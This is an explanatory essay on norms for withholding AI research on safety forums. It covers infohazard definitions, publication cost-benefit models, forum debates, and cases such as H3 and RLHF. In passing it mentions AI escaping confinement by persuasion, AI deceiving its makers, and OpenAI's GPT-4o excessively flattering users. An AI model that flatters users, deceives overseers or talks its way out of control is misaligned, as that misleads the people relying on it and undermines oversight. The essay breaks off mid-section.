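# Infohazard and capabilities-disclosure norms for posting on AI safety forums

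## What the norms are and where they came from

Infohazard and capabilities-disclosure norms are expectations, and in a few places written rules, about what people should publish on online AI safety forums. They exist because some of the people who worry most about powerful AI fear that their own writing could help someone build it. A researcher who follows the norms may leave a promising technique out of a post, show the draft to a colleague first, or decide not to write the post. The norms developed around three forums: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum.

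### The three forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009. According to its FAQ, the site grew out of a group blog where he had been posting essays on how to reason well. Its official subject is still human rationality, but its guide for new users says Yudkowsky had an ulterior motive in founding it, which was that he thought clearer reasoning would help people think about AI. According to its welcome page, the people who run the site today are motivated mainly by wanting powerful AI to turn out well. Professional researchers, students and amateurs all post there.

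The same team built the AI Alignment Forum for specialists. It opened as a trial in July 2018 and officially that October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. The forum's own *Welcome & FAQ!*, dated August 2021, says that several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts, but only 50 to 100 members could post without review. Those members worked at non-profits, university groups and companies that build AI, including OpenAI and DeepMind, so some of the people discussing how AI might go wrong were also building it.

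The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is part of the wider effective altruism movement, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good through evidence and argument. AI is one of their causes, alongside global poverty and animal welfare. The introductory page, EA Forum's *New?*, invites them to share ideas and coordinate. The forum's community overlaps with LessWrong's, and the LessWrong team notes in a funding appeal, Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, that the EA Forum runs on LessWrong's software.

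Anyone can read all three sites. The Alignment Forum vets who may post there, which protects quality but doesn't keep posts secret, because every post also appears automatically on LessWrong. A non-member's submission appears on LessWrong immediately, while reviewers take up to three days to decide whether to accept it to the Alignment Forum. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong, reports 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views for 2025.

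### Why safety writing can help AI developers

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research aims to make the systems more powerful. Alignment research aims to make them pursue what their designers, or humanity at large, intend. For a program that books holidays, capabilities research would include letting it search more airlines, or plan a three-week tour when it could previously plan only a weekend. Getting it to book the trip its user wants, and to report the cost honestly, would be alignment research.

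Alignment research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Suppose a researcher discovers that an AI booking program overspends because it loses track of instructions the user gave early in a long conversation. This is a finding about alignment, since it explains why the program departs from its user's wishes. But a company that only wants to sell a better booking program can use the same finding, and the improved program will keep track of everything else as well. When safety work unintentionally helps make AI more powerful, people on the forums call this side effect a capabilities externality.

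A community that studies how AI fails will keep making discoveries of this kind, because explaining a failure usually involves explaining how the system works. The sites' culture leads to more of them, since members like theories of intelligence for their own sake. LessWrong's FAQ defends the site's many posts on AI partly on the grounds that the field studies how minds work. The FAQ also lists "Are we in an AI overhang?" among the Alignment Forum's top-voted posts. That essay discusses whether developers could already build far more powerful systems than they had, a question that would also interest anyone with the money to try.

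Still, members did not come to the Alignment Forum for capabilities research. The forum's team asked 34 early users what they wanted to read. They gave practical work of the sort done by safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind 4.2 out of 5, and technical ideas with no clear link to alignment 2.2, where 2 meant one such post every three or four months. The survey is small and old, but it fits the usual complaint on the forums, which is about safety work that contains ideas useful for capabilities research.

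### Bostrom's definition

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in a 2009 draft of *Information Hazards*. The published version (Bostrom, 2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information and does not require that harm actually follow. Convergence Analysis, a research group, pointed out in *What are information hazards?* (2020) that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group also warned against applying the label to a whole field, such as biology, and preferred "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific way harm might come about.

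Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the kind of information shared. A data hazard consists of specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without specifics. The idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be all a competent engineer needs, and a demonstration that something is possible can lead others to copy it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a powerful idea that is already in print. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm and does not know which to try, so even a public discussion of the worst ones saves a long search. Forum posts rarely contain anything like a blueprint, so the worry about them is mostly about idea and attention hazards.

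In Bostrom's catalogue, "artificial intelligence hazard" means the danger from a program's own intelligence, such as a superintelligent system that talks its way out of confinement. A post that helps someone build such a system belongs instead under "development hazard", where progress in a field leads to greater technological powers and these have bad consequences, whether or not an enemy is involved. His example was the physicists whose basic research laid the groundwork for the atomic bomb.

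He also gave an argument for going slowly that anticipates much of what forum writers later said about AI. A country far ahead in military technology could do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Secrets leak, and they may leak faster as the gap widens, so inventing the next weapon may only hurry both sides towards more destructive wars.

Bostrom's list of the ways knowledge can do harm does not amount to a policy. He expressly left aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. He warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. He also saw that people who study catastrophic risks will be tempted to share their good ideas about them and may create a hazard by doing so, but he thought such study probably reduces risk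 on balance.

### The quarrel over the word

Forum users soon shortened "information hazard" to "infohazard". Some used it for information that harms whoever learns it, and others for information that harms the world if many people have it. In July 2022, Yudkowsky objected to the second use in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. He imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt a person, who might even profit by selling it, but society would be better off if nobody knew it. His realistic example was the genetic sequence of smallpox. He wanted to reserve "infohazard" for the stranger case in which a person would say "Don't tell me that", as someone halfway through a novel might say about the ending.

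Yudkowsky avoided the word because its use for information that harms the individual had given it "strange and mystical connotations", which he did not want to affect an ordinary argument about public danger. He considered "malinfo" and "sociohazard" instead. A user called shminux then suggested "outfohazard", but Yudkowsky found his mind kept changing it to "exfohazard", so he used that. The coinage appears to be his, adapted from shminux's suggestion, though the only account of it is his own note at the end of the post.

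Earlier usage did not support Yudkowsky. Bostrom's definition covers both harm to the knower and harm to others, and two years before Yudkowsky's post, Convergence Analysis had complained that people wrongly limited "information hazard" to the first kind. A commenter on the post added that people in biodefence already used the word in the broad sense and that it seemed fair to let them keep it. This is the better argument about usage, but Yudkowsky was right that the distinction matters, because the two kinds of harm call for different behaviour. A warning at the top of a post is enough to protect a reader from a spoiler, but it does not stop a reader who is looking for dangerous instructions.

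Forum writers use both "infohazard" and "exfohazard". Two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, the AI safety company Conjecture published an "Internal Infohazard Policy". "Exfohazard" had appeared in a post title by December 2022, according to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, and was still appearing in titles in 2025. It is sensible to keep Bostrom's broad meaning for "infohazard" and treat an exfohazard as one kind of infohazard, information that is safe for the person who knows it but harmful to others if it spreads. Nearly everything that AI safety writers withhold for fear of speeding up AI is an exfohazard.

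### The practices, and which of them are rules

Writers and forum staff have five main ways of dealing with such information. An author can publish an argument without the detail most useful to a developer, or publish nothing. An author can also ask a trusted reader to judge the risks of a draft. Researchers can share their work only within a closed group of named people or a single organisation. Moderators can remove a published post or edit out part of it. Authors or site operators can also try to keep text out of AI training, for example by adding a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the text out of their training data.

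These practices owe much to older discussions of dangerous biology. In 2021 Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, summarised the infohazard literature, and many of its examples came from biology, such as the reconstruction of the horsepox virus. The possible responses it listed included sharing only part of the information, sharing it with only some people, and rewording it to make misuse less likely.

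Informal norms, which have no official text, govern most of what happens on the forums. People learn them from what respected colleagues do, and anyone who breaks them meets with disapproval, perhaps an annoyed comment or a private message. Opinions differ about how strict the norms should be. Nonlinear cites a survey in which a few effective altruists said that certain groups were far more cautious about information hazards than experts in the relevant field thought necessary.

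The EA Forum has a written rule about infohazards. Its *Guide to norms on the Forum* lists "Information hazards that concern us" among the material that moderators discourage "and may delete or edit out". The moderators promise to tell authors when they remove something, and authors can appeal. But the wording lets moderators decide which hazards qualify, so a writer with a borderline idea about AI learns little from the rule except that removal is possible.

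Other written guidance encourages posting. The Alignment Forum's rule of thumb is that a thought worth raising at a research workshop, or with a colleague in the lab, is welcome on the site. This rule tests whether an idea is interesting, so one that would speed up AI development could easily pass. Writers also didn't seem to know of an agreed policy for AI research. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, titled a September 2020 post "Needed: AI infohazard policy", and in November 2022 another LessWrong user, Roman Leventov, was still asking what the best current policy was. Conjecture had a written policy, but it was an internal document for the company's own staff.

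### Timeline

The dates from 2020 to 2023 follow LessWrong's list of posts on information hazards.

- 2010: Yudkowsky deletes a LessWrong post about a thought experiment, later known as Roko's basilisk.
- 2018: MIRI adopts a nondisclosed-by-default policy, under which research stays private unless it decides to publish.
- March 2020: Ben Pace of the LessWrong team writes about the scope of the site's infohazard policies.
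- September 2020: Kosoy calls for an infohazard policy for AI.
- July 2022: Yudkowsky disputes the word, John Wentworth proposes privacy principles for alignment research, and Conjecture publishes its policy.
- May 2023: LessWrong users debate whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, could do harm.
- 2024: Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, appeals to others to stop publishing ideas about AI.
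- 2025–2026: Forum writers pay growing attention to AI systems that read their posts or train on them.

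## How a forum post could speed up AI development

A forum post can speed up AI development only if a developer reads it, believes the idea enough to spend time on it, tests it, and adopts it in a real system. Even then, the post makes little difference if the developer would have had the same idea a week later. The important measure is the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier a capability arrives because of the post.

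### The expected cost of a post

Since every step has to happen, the expected speed-up is a product:

expected speed-up = P(read) × P(believe) × P(test) × P(adopt) × P(new) × T

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. P(new) is the chance that the developer would not have had the idea soon anyway, and T is the time gained in that case.

To compare this harm with the benefit to safety, an author needs to measure both in the same unit. *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks* suggests time. By that measure, a post is worth publishing if it brings forward a solution to alignment by more than it brings forward a catastrophe.

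Suppose a safety researcher finds a cheap way to stop the AI booking program from losing track of early instructions, and wonders whether to post it. The table compares a post in which an unknown author describes only the idea with one in which a famous author shows the fix working. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Unknown author, idea only | Famous author, working demonstration |
|---|---|---|
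| A developer reads the post | 30% | 90% |
| The developer believes the idea | 10% | 60% |
| The developer tests it | 50% | 80% |
| The developer adopts it | 20% | 50% |
| The developer would not have had it soon | 30% | 30% |
| Time gained | 60 days | 60 days |
| Expected speed-up | 78 minutes | 3.9 days |

Now suppose the unknown author's post has a 5% chance of bringing safety work forward by ten days. Its expected benefit is half a day, about nine times its expected harm, so the author should publish. If fame and a demonstration triple the chance that safety researchers use the idea, the expected benefit rises to a day and a half. But the expected harm rises to 3.9 days, so the famous author should not publish.

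Small errors multiply in such a calculation. If the true value of each probability in the first column is twice the guess, the expected speed-up is 32 times as large, or about 1.7 days, and the unknown author should keep quiet too. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* discusses a similar formula, which divides the good a publication does for alignment by the harm it does by accelerating capabilities. The post argues that nobody can estimate these quantities reliably, and that if safety depends on an unknowable factor turning out well, perhaps the author should not share the work openly. That conclusion is too hasty, because the benefits of publishing are just as hard to know and silence gives them up for certain. The formula is still useful for finding which step a decision depends on.

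The time gained is also easy to overestimate, because reaching one capability early does not bring every later one forward by the same amount. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* explains why for language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. If agents are weak only because few people have invested in them, the neglect creates "dry tinder". When the incentives to invest grow, investment will rise quickly and developers will make the easy improvements in quick succession. A post that gives developers one of those improvements a year early may therefore bring dangerous AI forward by much less than a year.

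### Wentworth's "Nobody Cares" model

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that posts usually fail to speed up AI development because hardly anyone pays attention to them. He called this the "Nobody Cares" model in *Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research* (July 2022). The median paper gets roughly no citations, excluding self-citations, and most people who cite a paper have not read all of it. Machine learning also has many clever ideas that fail in practice. Learning whether a theoretical idea is an exception takes months of work and often further discoveries, so people who build AI sensibly ignore theory until somebody shows that it works.

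Impressive demonstrations and an author's reputation both draw AI developers' attention to a post. Wentworth concluded that theorists mostly need not worry about privacy if they publish no such demonstrations, are little known outside alignment, and are not working on anything that would directly advance capabilities by a lot. Obscurity stops protecting an author who later becomes famous, because new readers will go back to the old posts.

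Wentworth was stricter about ideas that developers could use at once. Even a handful of readers is too many for such an idea, since one of them may build the demonstration that makes everybody else pay attention. He would not publish it and might tell nobody about it. He saw less need to guard against spies, who were unlikely to publish what they stole. He thought extreme precautions made sense only when an adversary was likely to be watching and could immediately gain a great deal from the research. He also expected most secrecy to last only until the author had checked whether the idea mattered.

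Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the readers to worry about were pioneers, rather than average readers. He compared AI development to a contest to build the fastest vehicle, in which most people follow the news about trains. Someone who is trying to build the first rocket, and is stuck without heat-resistant tiles, will search the obscure literature on tiles. Such pioneers know what they are looking for and can recognise it without a demonstration. Wentworth accepted the point. Very little technical work existed on abstraction, his subject, so a pioneer looking for it could plausibly find his.

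Byrnes's objection is serious because the reader most likely to find an obscure idea is also the one it would save the most time. A developer can also pick up an idea without reading the original post. Another commenter pointed out that other alignment researchers may build on a post for years, until somebody turns the result into an impressive demonstration.

Another objection was that obscurity defeats the purpose of the research, since it is hard to see how work that nobody cares about will help anyone build safe AI. The researcher who raised it wanted the field to attract talented people, many of whom are motivated by recognition. The same researcher was willing to risk theory bringing powerful AI sooner, because AI built on a good theory seemed more likely to be safe than AI built by trial and error. If that is right, how developers reach powerful AI matters as well as how many days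 sooner they reach it.

Wentworth replied that the right people would find the work anyway, because anyone who thinks hard about alignment runs into the same questions. He agreed that practical tools for studying AI models need many users, but thought much of the theory behind them does not.

### When safety work is worth its side effects

Some alignment researchers use a simpler rule. They consider a piece of research good if it helps alignment more, relative to capabilities, than the average research now under way. Plenty of research, such as work on faster computer chips, does nothing for alignment, so the average is low and almost any safety work passes.

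A commenter on Wentworth's post turned the rule into a simple mathematical model. Suppose powerful AI arrives once the world has produced *C* more units of capabilities progress, and will be aligned only if the world has produced *A* more units of alignment progress by then. Everyone else produces *R* units of alignment for each unit of capabilities. A new paper adds *a* units of alignment and *c* of capabilities.

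Without the paper, the world has R × C units of alignment when the AI arrives. With it, other people produce only C − c units of capabilities before the AI arrives, so the total is:

R × (C − c) + a = R × C + (a − R × c)

The paper therefore increases the total if a/c is greater than R, which is the simple rule. But it changes whether the AI is aligned only if A lies between the totals with and without the paper.

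The rule changes if the author knows roughly how much progress is needed but not how well other researchers will do. The paper then helps if a/c, its ratio of alignment to capabilities progress, is greater than A/C, the ratio that the world needs to reach. Suppose the world now produces one unit of alignment for every ten of capabilities but needs one for every two, and that a paper offers one for every five. The paper beats the current average, but if that average holds, the AI will be unaligned with or without it. The paper can change the outcome only if other researchers get close to one for every two, and in that case it does harm because its own ratio is lower than the one needed.

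Two people can therefore agree about what a paper contains and still disagree about whether to publish it, because the more pessimistic one sets a higher standard for publishing. The commenter noted that, at the extreme, someone who thinks only a miracle can save humanity should want to delay all research to leave more time for the miracle.

Wentworth doubted that a better ratio was enough to avoid disaster. He also pointed out that the model works only if progress comes in units that can be added together, which may not be true of real discoveries. Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) avoids the second problem by treating research as a tree of technologies, like those in strategy games, where each discovery speeds up the ones connected to it. The tree includes both safe and unsafe versions of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable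 than people, and researchers want to reach the safe one first.

In this picture, a discovery's effect depends on what it leads to and on what other people are working on. A method for reading a model's goals might lead mainly to safe AI if researchers already have a way to correct those goals, but otherwise it might mainly help developers build stronger models. An author who counts only the discoveries that lead to safety can miss this risk. A commenter on a later post complained that safety research was quickly unlocking useful technologies but still seemed on course to reach red before yellow.

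However, researchers disagree about what the tree looks like. When a reader of Steiner's post asked about this, the reply was that an author should take disagreement seriously but sometimes go ahead anyway. That advice risks the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone and the one who most overrates the action takes it. Wentworth thought this was less of a problem than it sounds, because it arises only when many people have the same idea, and such an idea will probably not stay secret for long.

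### Leake's case for near-total silence

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Tamsin Leake, 2024) took the most restrictive position. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, an organisation that studies the theory behind AI agents. She argued that nearly every idea about AI is potentially an exfohazard, and that researchers should discuss such ideas only in private with people they trust. She wanted LessWrong to teach people to reason better instead, so that some of those who build AI would realise they should stop.

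She asked authors to consider whether a post helps alignment more than capabilities, since what matters is that alignment researchers succeed first. In her view, safety research rarely does, because any design for an aligned AI is only a few changes away from an unaligned one. She considered work that makes AI easier to understand or more helpful even worse, because it helps anyone who wants to build AI, and most of those people are not trying to build it safely. She added that alignment researchers may need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do, if the people who choose to work on alignment tend to be better reasoners.

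Leake argued that publicity is a matter of degree, so an idea being already out there does not justify repeating it. If a ship has "85% sailed", nobody should push it to 87%. Even a reminder can be what Bostrom called an attention hazard. Wentworth had argued that an idea that has been public for a while without catching on evidently does not spread easily, so mentioning it again will probably change little. Leake is right that repetition can raise the chance that a developer notices an idea, but for an ordinary author the increase is likely to be tiny.

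She argued that a tiny effect is no excuse, because many small harms add up, and that an author should ask only whether a post pushes in the right direction. But a post can push in both directions, and an author can rarely tell the net direction without some idea of how large each effect is. For example, a post that speeds up dangerous AI by an hour and safety work by a day has a good net effect. Another commenter objected that if no capabilities progress is acceptable, nobody can discuss AI in a group at all.

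Leake conceded that alignment would be harder to solve if researchers stopped publishing. She thought the tradeoff was worthwhile because alignment needs more sequential work, which has to happen one step after another and so takes time however many people help. She admitted that nobody had built a good way to share research privately, and suggested that authors keep their ideas to themselves until someone did.

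She was less absolute in the comments, where she said she wanted people to weigh whether to publish, because many did so without thinking about it. She also approved of publishing most work on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to instil them, though she thought some of it could backfire too. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* had been milder than her post, saying only that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research private and that those reasons may be outweighed.

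Bostrom's warning that hiding an idea can reveal its value also applies when researchers suddenly stop publishing. A commenter on Wentworth's post brought up Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who urged Stalin to build an atomic bomb and pointed out that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. AI developers would notice a similar silence on the forums only if they already read alignment research closely, and Leake and Wentworth disagreed about how many do.

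### How useful safety researchers' ideas are

Several people who replied to Leake shared her concern about capabilities but thought her estimates were wrong. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who posts as "leogao", said that coming up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot is very hard, and that persuading anybody the idea is right is nearly as hard, since everyone in the field is busy promoting their own favourite plan for building powerful AI. He thought that developers lack knowledge of which ideas are correct, so they ignore an untested idea unless a highly respected researcher endorses it.

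Another safety researcher agreed and pointed to the history of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Some successful techniques worked for reasons other than the ones their inventors gave, and many brilliant ideas proved useless. The researcher made an exception for tricks that improve training or make better use of computer chips, saying authors should think again before publishing one they have confirmed in even a small experiment. But authors are unlikely to do this by accident, the researcher added, because they would have to go out of their way to test the trick.

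A commenter in a different LessWrong discussion thought that somebody at each leading laboratory has probably already had almost any idea an alignment researcher might publish. But that person may have no say over the company's research, or may not believe in the idea enough to pursue it. The commenter was answering someone who often had ideas that seemed unlikely to occur to anyone else. Both could be right about different ideas. Even a familiar idea could speed up AI development if a post gave an employee the evidence to persuade a sceptical manager.

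Lawrence Chan, who posts as "LawrenceC", gave the most detailed reply. He believed that very few capabilities insights, perhaps none, had come from alignment work. He would also have expected this in advance, since research aimed at one problem should usually help with that problem more than with a neighbouring one. He acknowledged that some research labelled "alignment" is really capabilities research and that the people doing it should perhaps stop. He would agree with Leake if he thought that all alignment work was useless for alignment, and he took this to be their main disagreement.

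Chan also argued that alignment researchers need outside criticism more than capabilities researchers do. A capabilities researcher can change a model and see whether its score improves. Someone with a theory of how an AI might deceive its makers often has no such test and depends on colleagues to find mistakes. If Chan is right, Leake was wrong to say that alignment researchers have less need of other people's ideas.

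Chan asked for examples of safety posts that had helped capabilities. He thought a few clear cases would probably persuade many people to publish less, and that this would outweigh the harm of drawing attention to them. If the examples were too dangerous to name, he suggested, a trusted third party could check them and confirm only that they exist. Another participant had refused to give examples, saying that this would miss the point. That refusal is consistent, but it leaves other readers unable to judge whether the worry is well founded, so Chan's suggestion of a third party is a good idea.

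Chan's own claim is limited evidence because it is one informed researcher's impression, and companies do not usually announce which forum posts gave them ideas. If only one post in several thousand matters a great deal and most have no effect, a reader could look through hundreds without finding one that does. Chan anticipated this objection and said that people who raise it still need to explain why a safety post is a likely place for such a rare idea.

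### The ten-to-one argument

A commenter whom others addressed as Ryan, probably the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought that more than ten people were working on capabilities for every one working on safety. He calculated that if the two groups were equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities research by less than 10%. He compared this with a hypothetical 50% slowdown in safety research if safety researchers stopped publishing.

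These percentages describe different things, but one further step makes them comparable. Suppose that publishing safety work speeds up capabilities research by a fraction g, and that silence slows down safety research by a fraction s. If dangerous AI would arrive after T years of silence, it arrives after T/(1 + g) years when researchers publish. Safety researchers who publish therefore complete T/(1 + g) years' worth of work before it arrives, and silent ones complete (1 − s) × T. Publishing leaves the world with more safety work if:

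s > g/(1 + g)

Even if g were the full 10%, publishing would be better as long as silence slowed safety research by more than about 9%. If silence halved safety progress, safety posts would have to double the speed of capabilities research before silence became the better choice. The assumption of equal ability therefore matters little, because Ryan's conclusion would hold even if safety researchers were several times as good at capabilities work as capabilities researchers are.

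The 50% is a weaker assumption, since Ryan used it only for the sake of argument. Researchers who still talked to trusted colleagues might lose much less. If they lost 2%, a speed-up of just over 2% in capabilities would justify silence. Chan suggested that researchers form small, high-trust groups, share work inside them first, and release it more widely after considering the side effects. Such groups would do little for newcomers, and one reader asked how unknown researchers could establish themselves without publishing.

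The calculation also assumes that all safety work is equally valuable and goes faster when people share it. Leake would deny both assumptions. If most published safety research does not make AI safer, losing half of it does little harm. And if one person has to do the important work step by step, publication barely speeds it up, while any delay to capabilities gives that person more time.

Head counts are also a poor guide if a rare safety idea has a huge commercial effect. One participant gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ryan doubted the example and thought that people concerned about safety may well have brought powerful AI closer, but mainly by working on capabilities directly.

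Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, argued that when research makes AI more helpful in the short run, it also makes AI more profitable, and the profits attract investment in building stronger systems. Investors do not have to compensate everyone else for the risk this creates. If he is right, a safety technique could bring dangerous AI closer without teaching developers anything about how to build it. However, the argument applies mainly to techniques that improve products, and few forum posts contain one that is ready for use.

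### Secret methods and AI research agents

These arguments date from 2022 to 2024. Since then, the leading laboratories have kept many of their best methods secret and have begun to give AI agents part of their research work, and both changes affect the estimate.

Leading laboratories keep some of their research secret, which makes it more likely that one of them already has the idea in a post. *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks* applies this reasoning to models that companies release for anyone to download. Such a model may be better than what the public has but no better than what the best laboratories have in private, in which case it helps alignment researchers without advancing the frontier. A forum post that improves on published methods may likewise contain nothing new to those laboratories.

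A forum poster cannot check whether the leading laboratories already know an idea. A participant in Leake's thread noted that people outside the big laboratories often do not know where the frontier is and so overestimate how original their ideas are. Developers who are behind don't know the leaders' methods either, and they may learn a good deal from a post. If it helps them catch up, the leaders may respond by moving faster.

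AI agents weaken the protection that Wentworth described, which depends on developers having little time to read theory and on ideas taking months to test. An agent can read far more posts than a person, and if it can also run a small experiment on each promising idea, developers no longer have to believe in an idea before trying it. Experiments still use computer time, which laboratories have to ration, so agents will not test everything.

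Suppose that agents change the odds for the unknown author's post about the booking program. Again with invented numbers, the chance that a developer reads it rises from 30% to 90%, the chance that the idea seems worth trying rises from 10% to 30%, and the chance of a test rises from 50% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the expected speed-up rises from 78 minutes to 21 hours, which is more than the half day that the post is worth to safety. But agents that work so widely would also have many ideas of their own. If the chance that the laboratory would have missed this one falls from 30% to 5%, and the time gained falls from 60 days to 20, the expected speed-up drops to 70 minutes, slightly less than the original 78.

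Agents can also help safety researchers find and use one another's work, so a post's benefits may grow along with its harms. Ryan's ratio becomes less informative because it is based on headcount, and the companies can run many more agents than safety groups can afford. This difference in agents probably makes the safety field's share of capabilities progress even smaller.

How much agents change the estimate depends on the idea. An agent that can test a routine improvement could probably have suggested it too, so posting one matters less than it used to. People have more reason than in 2022 to be careful about posting an unusual idea from a direction that the laboratories have ignored, particularly if it is easy to test, because obscurity no longer protects such an idea as well as it did.

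## Cases in which safety work was said to have advanced capabilities

The examples Chan requested are easier to find in research papers than in forum posts. The two best-known cases are H3, a language-model design whose inventors drew on interpretability research, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped to develop. Both were useful to developers, but people disagree about how soon developers would have had them anyway.

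### H3 and induction heads

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token (a word or part of a word) with the tokens before it. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid these comparisons by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text and updating it with each token, but in 2022 they were still clearly worse than Transformers at language.

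To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, turned to work by Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who had studied the internals of Transformers to learn how they pick up patterns from their input text. Olsson's group attributed most of this ability to components called induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a travel itinerary has mentioned the "Hotel Miramar" once, an induction head will predict "Miramar" after the next "Hotel".

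Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks of this kind. In one, a model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by another "a", and should answer "2". The attention model got every answer right, while two existing state space models scored 86% and 78%. In the other task, a model has to recall what came after a special marker. The attention model also got every answer right on this task, while the same two state space models scored 36% and 7%.

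The researchers concluded that state space models were bad at recalling what followed a particular token and at comparing tokens far apart, so they designed the H3 layer to do both. One part of the layer briefly stores the previous token. When "2" arrives, the layer can detect that it came after "a" and store it in a longer-lasting memory. When "a" appears again, the layer outputs the "2". H3 scored 100% on the marker task and 99.8% on the pairs task.

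It also did well on ordinary text. The table gives the perplexity of small models with about 125 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Gated State Spaces is the older model that scored 7% on the marker task.

| Model | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
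| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary Transformer of the same size scored 20.6, so H3 alone nearly matched it, and H3 with two attention layers beat it. Fu and colleagues then built hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which predicted text slightly better than comparable open Transformers. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer.

The right-hand column makes interpretability's contribution look smaller. With two attention layers, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 points of H3, although it had failed the tests that inspired H3's design. At least at this size, someone who knew nothing about induction heads could have got most of the improvement by adding a little attention to the older model.

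Other parts of the paper drew little on Anthropic's work. The test with pairs came from a 2016 paper by different researchers, and H3 trained quickly because of a new algorithm that suited the hardware. Fu and colleagues were already trying to make state space models compete with Transformers, so they would probably have found the weakness without Olsson's work. Finding it months later seems more likely than years later, though this is a guess.

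### What became of H3

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, presented H3 as a real example of interpretability research advancing capabilities, a danger its author had thought was mostly theoretical. The author doubted that H3 would bring powerful AI much closer, or that Hyena would, a later design whose inventors also credited the work on induction heads. Such architectures seemed unlikely to become state of the art. But the author took H3 as evidence that understanding AI systems better also helps people make them more powerful, and called this a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. The author ended undecided, because alignment probably needs interpretability and keeping the work private would slow it down a great deal.

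Chan replied that the paper should not change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, and as far as he knew, none had improved the leading models. Another researcher thought that interpretability was still far from dangerous and that barriers to sharing it would harm the field. This researcher also told newcomers to worry less, since a first piece of work rarely has any effect, good or bad.

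Chan's argument soon weakened. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a state space model that can select, token by token, what to keep in memory. The paper tested the model on an induction task and cited Olsson and colleagues. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, the model handled far longer ones. In March 2024, after reading the paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability helps capabilities, although he still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit.

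An experiment in the Mamba paper supports his doubt. In a copying task, the new selective memory raised accuracy from 57.0% to 99.7% in a model with H3's architecture, and from 56.4% to 99.8% in one with Mamba's. The architecture made almost no difference. Mamba's inventors may have learned from H3 what to test, but the gain came from the new memory.

Developers now use these designs in large models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of open models built mainly from Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers. Mamba-2 is a successor to Mamba that H3's co-author Tri Dao helped invent, and a mixture of experts runs only part of the network for each token. Like H3's hybrids, the models keep just a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model in the family, about 200 times the size of the largest H3 model. NVIDIA reports that it processes text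 five times as fast as other leading open models at similar accuracy, but some of that speed comes from features unrelated to state space models.

The case study therefore underestimated this type of architecture. It is harder to tell whether the architecture has affected the most capable models, because companies that keep their models closed disclose little about how they build them.

People who promote interpretability also cite H3. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models. He was answering critics who say the field produces no practical improvements, which gave him a reason to be generous with the credit. He admitted that he knew of no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour,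 and as far as is publicly known, interpretability played no part in fixing it.

If Potts is right on both points, interpretability has so far advanced capabilities more than safety. A commenter on the case study similarly complained that researchers had tried to use interpretability to improve capabilities far more often than to improve alignment, and recommended research aimed narrowly at models' values. Others replied that broad research may reveal dangers nobody knew to look for, and that interpretability had already inspired ways of steering a model by altering its internal signals.

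### The dispute over RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The first model then learns by trial and error to give answers that the second one scores highly.

After its initial training, a language model predicts how a text will continue, so it may follow a question with more questions. Critics say RLHF helped turn such models into profitable assistants. Habryka made this case soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between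 Google and Microsoft.

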